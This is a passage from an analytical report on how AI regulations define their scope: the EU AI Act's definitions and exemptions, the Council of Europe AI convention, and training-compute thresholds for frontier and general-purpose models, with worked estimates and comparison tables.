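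z = −3 + 2u + 0.9m − 0.1y

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who has used half the available credit, missed one payment and been a customer for five years has a z of −1.6, which gives a p of about 17%. If the bank rejects everyone above 10%, it rejects this applicant.

Under the wording of Article 3(1), the scoring system is an AI system. It runs on a computer, produces a prediction without a person specifying the result, and has the explicit objective of matching the past record as closely as possible. It derived its weights from data, and its output affects whether someone gets a loan. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so the bank would have duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight.

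The guidelines make the answer less certain because they mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in the paragraph on optimisation. They add that such models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on the day of publication that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. Data Protection Report wrote more cautiously that such methods could fall outside the definition. ICCL concluded the day after publication that the definition still covered logistic regression when an organisation uses it to make decisions about people.

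ICCL argues that the paragraph concerns systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and that regression appears there only as an example. A later paragraph distinguishes adjustments that make a computation run faster from adjustments to a system's decision-making model, and a credit score depends on the latter. ICCL also points out that, under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of these should be enough. ICCL's reading is the better one, since the bank is not using regression to speed up another calculation. The bank's lawyers could still argue for exclusion, because lenders have used logistic regression for decades and long use favours exclusion under the guidelines.

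A second bank might use the same formula with weights that a loan officer chose from experience. That system follows rules defined solely by a person, so it falls outside the Act, even though it rejects the same applicant. A third bank uses software to fit the weights, then freezes them and copies them into a spreadsheet. Its system should still count as AI, because the Commission does not require every element of the definition to be present in both the building and use stages. An inspector could not tell from the two banks' spreadsheets alone which bank the Act covered.

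Whether the gap matters depends on the type of harm. The Czech government argued in 2021 that regressions do not pose risks similar to those of complex, autonomous systems. This is plausible for risks that come from opacity, since anyone with the formula can see why the bank rejected the applicant. It is less convincing for discrimination, because a short formula can disadvantage a group just as much as a long one. EU data protection law would still apply to all three banks, so a system that falls outside the AI Act would still be partly regulated.

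### Exempting military and security uses

Governments can also reach agreement by exempting certain users or purposes without changing the definition of AI. The 2021 proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to the text reproduced in a second set of comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). In the first set, nine governments wanted to add national security: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

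The EU treaties already make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and according to France the Commission considered it outside the Act by nature. France and Sweden doubted that the Court of Justice would agree without an explicit clause, and Sweden cited recent judgments in support. The Czech government objected that an intelligence agency would be exempt if it built a tool itself but would need a product that complied with the Act if it bought one. Malta, by contrast, wanted the Act to cover military systems too, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human-rights impact assessment.

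The Council's 2022 position went against Malta and exempted military, defence and national-security uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* describes this exemption as the will of a number of member states. The final Act keeps the exemption for systems used exclusively for those purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor. The Act still covers civilian uses of systems first built for the military, as Estonia had requested.

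Rewording Article 3(1) could not have given these governments what they wanted, because the exemption depends on how a system is used. The Act covers facial recognition software when police use it to find a burglar, but not when an intelligence service uses the same software solely for national security. The exemption therefore excludes uses that someone reading only the definition would assume were covered, including some forms of state surveillance that could do serious harm.

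### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took a similar approach in its convention on AI, which takes its definition of an AI system almost verbatim from the OECD's revised text. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the convention was adopted on 17 May 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and 11 non-member states, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The convention requires its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

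The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" towards the same ends.

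Journalists who followed the talks reported that the United States pressed to exclude private companies, while the European Commission wanted to include them. The choice between two methods let both sides accept the text. The security exemption was probably an easier concession, since EU governments had insisted on such an exemption in EU law.

Parties have already used this freedom differently, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act, so most of the Act's gaps are likely to carry over.

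The treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU. A Council of Europe leaflet counts every G7 member among them, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

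According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The flexible terms attracted the United States, which signed on the first day, but signing does not oblige a government to carry out a treaty that it has not ratified and that is not yet in force.

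## Training-compute thresholds and what they miss

A compute threshold avoids the argument over what "infers" means because it ties a law's reach to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders can often estimate that number from how many parameters (adjustable values) the model has and how many tokens (words and word fragments) it learned from.

### Counting the operations

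The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

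| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | Below both 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | Between them |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | Below both |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters used for each token, because the rest add no computation. If they counted all 671 billion, their estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be 6.0×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. A developer can therefore make a model larger, and let it store more knowledge, with little increase in the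 compute counted.

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25 operations, only about 6% more than the formula does.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model backed by the South Korean government, whose developers planned to train it on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. If each chip peaks at 2.25×10^15 operations a second and reaches 30% of that, the total is about 2.1×10^24 FLOP. Setting the share at 100% gives an upper limit. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of an existing model, estimates 4.6×10^23 FLOP for the larger version of the model, with an upper limit of 7.1×10^23.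 On either figure, the model stays outside the EU's systemic-risk tier.

Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. Erben and colleagues would include everything that directly changes the finished model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of what developers spend on research computing goes to work other than final training runs, so this rule omits a lot. Erben and colleagues would also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. But the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

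Regulators also have to rely on the compute figure that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to verify it. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring every developer to estimate compute by both methods, and investigating when the two estimates differ or when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute.

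### The thresholds in force

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, compares the EU's training-compute threshold with those of three US states. South Korea sets its threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut |
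| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Defines a frontier model; the strictest duties also require $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California's wording since amendments in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California's threshold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Triggers safety duties |

Many well-known models fall between the two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 models that developers had disclosed by mid-2025 and that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 for which it gives a figure, 23 are below 10^26, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The exceptions are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure of 1.5×10^26 is speculative. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor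 of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is enough to move several models across the EU threshold of 10^25, but rarely across both thresholds.

Epoch AI estimates that the French developer Mistral used 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, which puts the model above the EU's threshold. But Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, judged that as of July 2026 neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model that reached California's threshold. The EU's lower threshold therefore puts a burden on its own leading developer that California's does not.

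President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 but set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of the laws in the table has an equivalent. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none, so a specialised model that could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside all five laws on compute alone.

### Why legislators agree on compute

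Developers can estimate compute before training, so a law can require early notice. Erben and colleagues think a company could be reasonably certain, one to three weeks before the final run begins, that it will cross a threshold.

Compute is also expensive, so it is easy to see who is likely to be exempt. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A university or start-up can therefore tell without legal advice that it is out of scope. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, counts this among the main attractions of compute thresholds, since regulators can target powerful models without burdening small companies and academics. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*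 (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

The threshold imposed even less of a burden when governments first chose it. Center for Data Innovation points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the threshold applied to no existing product. In the model above, this raised the chance of adoption because almost nobody had an immediate reason to object. But the threshold is weak evidence about danger, because it was set just above the largest models of 2023 and Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it.

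### How ability gets below the threshold

The most general cause of lost coverage is that developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, through cleaner data, better network designs and better training methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the month of Biden's order, would require about 10^25 by April 2026.

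Newer figures suggest that progress has been at least that fast. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That matches a doubling every nine months. DeepSeek's gains look faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version (before its final training stages) is comparable to the older V4-Pro base in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The formula gives 4.3×10^24 FLOP for the newer model and 9.7×10^24 for the older one, so DeepSeek more than halved the compute within months. However, this is one company's comparison of its own models, and a single pair is weak evidence about the average.

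In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause covering distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed it.

Developers also use distillation within a single project, so the project's compute total depends on which steps are counted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained separate models as experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. Erben and colleagues would count the compute these experts use to produce outputs for the final model, but not the compute used to train them. If a developer instead merges specialised models by combining their parameters, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to specialise each one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its smallest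 model was made with both methods, by merging two experts and then refining the result through distillation. Two companies could thus use the same amount of compute to train experts and report different totals.

Reinforcement learning, usually a late stage of training, also weakens the link between compute and ability. Erben and colleagues note that techniques of this kind can greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of compute, and that ability now correlates less strongly with pre-training compute (the compute used in the first, longest stage). DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute budget for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on post-training, the stages after pre-training. The EU and California both include post-training compute in the total, but their rules count every operation equally, even though a small amount of training on hacking exercises might add more danger than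 a much larger amount of training on general text.

No training threshold counts the compute a model uses after release. A reasoning model performs better when it writes out more intermediate steps, or when it tries a problem more times and keeps the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order addresses this use of compute. V4-Flash was trained with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the training compute of V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the two models achieve comparable results on reasoning tasks when V4-Flash has a larger budget for thinking. V4-Flash still trails on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require a model to act over many steps, so extra thinking can replace some training compute but not all of it. Customers often pay for the extra thinking, and a law on developers does not cover them.

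### Where the best open-weight models fall

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good test of the thresholds because their developers often publish the numbers used in the formula. InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) gives these numbers for Kimi K2, and the rest come from DeepSeek's reports.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
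|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3×10^24 |

All four models are below the EU threshold on pre-training alone, but 3% more compute would put V4-Pro over it. If DeepSeek used the same share of compute for post-training as it did for R1, V4-Pro's total is about 1.2×10^25, which is above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American threshold.

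Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's documentation (*Kimi K3*). At that size, it would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations with about 16 trillion training tokens but would need about 160 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, so K3 is probably above the EU threshold and, unless its post-training was enormous, below the American one.

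These are strong models. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. Kimi K3 came closer at release, scoring 57.1 on an index of tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked its developer third in the world on peak performance. The models are also popular. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight.

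The 10^26 threshold already misses models that were near the frontier in mid-2026. The EU's threshold does better, since it probably covers Kimi K3 and may cover V4-Pro, but V4.1-Flash looks clearly below it. How much these gaps matter depends on which abilities cause harm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model equals closed frontier models on standard tests of computer work but lags on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. If the worst danger is help with biological weapons, that lag matters a lot, and the scores on computer work exaggerate how serious it is to miss the model. Those scores are probably a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks.

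The gap is likely to last because the companies in it have less compute and more reason to use it sparingly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### The growing number of models above the threshold

Developers are training models with more compute even as each operation yields more ability, so a fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, assuming that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms.

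GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. These figures include only notable models, meaning ones that are widely used, highly cited or otherwise significant, and count each new training run once. A law that treated every later variant as a separate model would cover more.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that a definition meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. That is too broad if the purpose is to watch the few most advanced models, since the two-hundredth model above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be far from the frontier. It is less clearly too broad if the purpose is to control a particular danger. Because algorithms are improving, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 should be more capable than Grok-3 was. If Grok-3's capabilities justified scrutiny, the later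 model's do too, unless society has learned to defend itself in the meantime.

Erben and colleagues describe the same choice of purpose and prefer to track the frontier, using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, because tracking the frontier requires raising it, while tracking a fixed level of ability requires lowering it as algorithms improve.

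### A measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of these thresholds, published an essay against them in 2024 while heading Cohere's research lab. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) condenses her case for policymakers. She argues that compute is a poor guide to a model's ability, because data quality and later refinements also matter. She also argues that ability is a poor guide to risk, which depends on where and how people use the model as well. Finally, FLOP are hard to count consistently, which she says encourages developers to game the threshold.

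Hooker's evidence on the first point includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The gap is smaller in compute, which is what the laws measure. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives 7.2×10^23 operations for the first and 3.8×10^24 for the second. The better model had 4% of the parameters but 19% of the compute. This still supports Hooker, but improvements in algorithms between the two releases account for part of the discrepancy.

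Lennart Heim, a co-author of the Erben study, and Leonie Koessler accepted much of this criticism in a 2024 paper but still defended thresholds. They argue that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model, not its compute, should determine which safety measures a developer must take. On this view, Hooker's examples show that compute is an imprecise measure of risk, but a first filter doesn't need to be precise. Defenders can also ask what would replace compute, since a law must identify which models it covers before anyone can test them.

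Using a compute threshold as an initial filter works better against over-inclusion than under-inclusion. If the filter picks out a harmless model, an evaluator can examine it and lighten its duties, with some wasted effort. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the evaluator, so the law needs another way to cover it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute. California's SB 53 uses the threshold as its definition, so a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP stays outside that law even if tests after its release show that it can do everything the legislature feared.

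## The "general-purpose" category in the EU AI Act

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose AI models, a category that did not exist in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, the use a provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Software for screening job applicants therefore falls under the rules for hiring software before anyone uses it. A large language model has no such purpose. One customer can use it to rank applicants and another to write birthday poems, and the developer may not know about either use.

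If drafters had treated every general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, every chatbot would have been subject to the full set of duties. But if the duties start only when somebody uses the model that way, they fall on a person who knows little about the model. *Lineage Entries*, a set of notes on influential AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, gives the example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. Under the final Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The teacher or the school might then owe risk management and documentation for a model that neither can inspect, though the notes treat the point as unclear. Making the model's developer responsible instead is also difficult, because the developer cannot predict every high-risk use. If it trained a separate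 model for each use, the models would no longer be general-purpose.

### The compromise of 2023

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned this gap into a political problem. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, then a common name for large models that can be adapted to many tasks. According to Lenhart and colleagues, developers would have had to publish a series of disclosures regardless of the model's risk category. The Commission suggested tiers, with more duties for the most capable models.

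In a joint paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments wanted to protect young European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. They needed only one more government to block the Act in the Council, because a blocking minority requires at least four governments representing over 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%.

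Negotiators reached a deal that December after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. These two sets of duties follow the tiered design from the simple model above.

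| Version | Models with duties of their own | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | None | Model developers | Businesses that build high-risk products on other firms' models |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Those businesses, and anyone who would use the disclosures | Every developer, including small European ones |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | None beyond codes of conduct | European developers, and American ones too | Businesses that build on the models |
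| Final Act | All general-purpose models lightly, the most advanced heavily | Businesses that build on the models, copyright holders, and small developers compared with Parliament's text | Developers of the most advanced models |

The deal did not spare Mistral for long, since only seven months later it released Mistral Large 2, which probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Open-source developers who publish a model's parameters under a free licence need not write the technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. This exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. It also covers fewer models than the popular use of "open source" suggests, because the Commission rejects licences that require companies with many users to seek extra permission. Meta's Llama licences have had such a clause.

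### The definition in Article 3(63)

*Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, whether as a download or through a chatbot on a website.

The definition mentions self-supervision, a kind of training in which the answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to guess words hidden from a text. Wang and colleagues consider this the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models, but they point out that BERT, an older language model, also learned this way and cannot write fluent new text. The Act avoids this problem by treating self-supervision as typical but not required.

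The Act does not define "competently". Lenhart and colleagues note that the Commission's later guidance does not explain it either, and that incompetence in people is often a reason to regulate them. A model that gives poor medical, legal and financial advice might therefore fall outside the category, even though the poor quality of its advice is what could hurt someone.

The Act also exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission limits this exemption by treating some internal uses as a release, such as running a model in a process essential to a service for customers. A model that a company uses only to help its own researchers still seems to fall outside the Act, even if it is the company's most capable model.

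### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore changes as the most advanced models improve. If a model scores 70 on some broad measure of ability when the best models score 72, it would probably qualify. If the best models score 90 a year later, a new model that scores 70 probably would not, even though it is as capable as the earlier one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the term does not refer to a fixed level.

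The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" these high-impact capabilities. Older, simpler software can also discriminate or manipulate its users, so it is also unclear whether such harms count as systemic when a general-purpose model causes them. Lenhart and colleagues report that people involved in drafting the Act's code of practice (a voluntary guide to complying with it) debated this question.

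Nobody can measure high-impact capabilities before training a model, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction. An estimate of 9×10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable even if the true total turns out to be 1.17×10^25, but the provider must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold.

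A provider that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with the notification. It can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast test results and details such as the model's size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2×10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 10^26.

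Safeguards do not help a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but a filter stops it, the Commission still classifies the model as posing a systemic risk and treats the filter as one way of meeting the duties that follow. Those duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the argument succeeds, they end on the day the Commission informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

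The gap between the relative test and the fixed number is growing. Grok-3 used about 46 times the threshold in early 2025, so the provider of a model that barely passes 10^25 FLOP today has a good argument that the model is nowhere near the frontier. The Commission can correct this over-inclusion case by case under the Act, but each case takes staff time that could go to examining more dangerous models. Providers also have to prepare a file before getting any relief, and some may decide that complying is easier.

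### The 10^23 indicator

Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold, so a small developer had no simple way to tell whether its model was general-purpose. The Commission supplied a threshold on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under its guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

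The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from a passage in the Act's preamble suggesting that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By the usual formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's draft of April 2025 had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the threshold because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. The change also benefited commercial developers whose models fell between the two thresholds.

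The type of output matters because the Commission believes language gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities. A model that handles language can communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators do less, but the Commission includes them because their users can ask for almost any picture.

The facts about a model can override both parts of the indicator. A model that meets the indicator is not general-purpose if it does only one job, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the indicator. The chatbots in this table are invented, while the other two models are the Commission's examples.

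| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens | 1.8×10^23 | Text | General-purpose |
| Chatbot with 1 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens | 6×10^22 | Text | Not general-purpose, unless unusually versatile |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Text | Not general-purpose, because it does one job |
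| Weather model | 10^24 | Forecasts | Not general-purpose, because of its output and its single job |

Distillation makes the exception for versatile small models important, since the compute used for the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. But an exception based on ability brings back the uncertainty the number was meant to remove. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Lenhart and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the Commission can revise guidance much more easily than the EU can amend the Act. They doubt that even guidance will keep up with the leading developers.

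### The one-third rule

Many businesses take somebody else's model and train it further. If each of them became a provider, the Act would cover a huge number of firms that had made only minor changes. The Commission therefore regards a business as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines treat further training as an indicator of such a change if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

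Kimi K2, the Chinese open-weight model from the previous section, took about 3.0×10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is about 1.0×10^24. A company that trains it on another 6 trillion tokens uses 1.2×10^24 FLOP and becomes the provider of the new model. A law firm that trains it on 10 billion tokens of contracts uses 1.9×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute, and does not become a provider. Since the compute needed for a given amount of text grows with the size of the model, a company reaches the threshold roughly when it adds a third as much data as the original developer used. For Kimi K2 this is more than 5 trillion tokens, far more than an ordinary customer would attempt.

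A company that modifies a model using more than one third of the original training compute has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Act presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third threshold is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

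Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other. This can be much stricter. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows the total can use up to 3.3×10^25 before it becomes a provider, while one that can't find or estimate the total can use only a tenth of that.

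The rule clearly benefited businesses that adapt models, and the Commission concedes that few current modifications would meet it. But it misses small changes with large effects. Removing a model's trained refusals takes very little compute, and two companies that each add a quarter of the original compute in turn would both stay below the one-third threshold. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that a small modification had changed the systemic risk significantly. That might work against a careless company, but someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to comply with any documentation rule.

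The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duties therefore continue through each new version, and it cannot use the one-third rule to escape them.

### Coverage and enforcement in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). There still seems to be no reliable public count. The Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, says that "a handful of companies" develop such models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Both can be true, since each large developer trains several models.

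The signatories of the code of practice give some idea of which companies are in the upper tier. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. Signing does not prove that a company has a model in the upper tier, and a company that does have one remains in the tier even if it refuses to sign. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, even as a free download, so it probably applies to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Few firms are in the tier, but they probably account for most of the danger it is meant to address.

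No provider is publicly known to have contested its classification, though one could have done so unnoticed because the Commission has to protect business secrets in these proceedings. Pressure over the threshold itself has been more visible. Bertuzzi reported that governments and experts had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Being covered by the general-purpose category has had practical consequences only since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office prefers to start with informal technical discussions. It has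 145 staff, 38 of them on the AI safety team, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some widely used older models do not yet have to meet the duties.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the upper tier's threshold. The presumption is still set at 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The omnibus did change the timetable for the rules on uses. High-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse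 material or sexual content of people without their consent.

These delays reversed the Act's original priorities, which put high-risk uses first. At the end of 2026, the Commission will be able to fine the developer of a language model for poor documentation, but the high-risk duties for a hiring tool built on that model will not apply for another year.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they surveyed do not define general-purpose AI.

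### Whether generality is the right test

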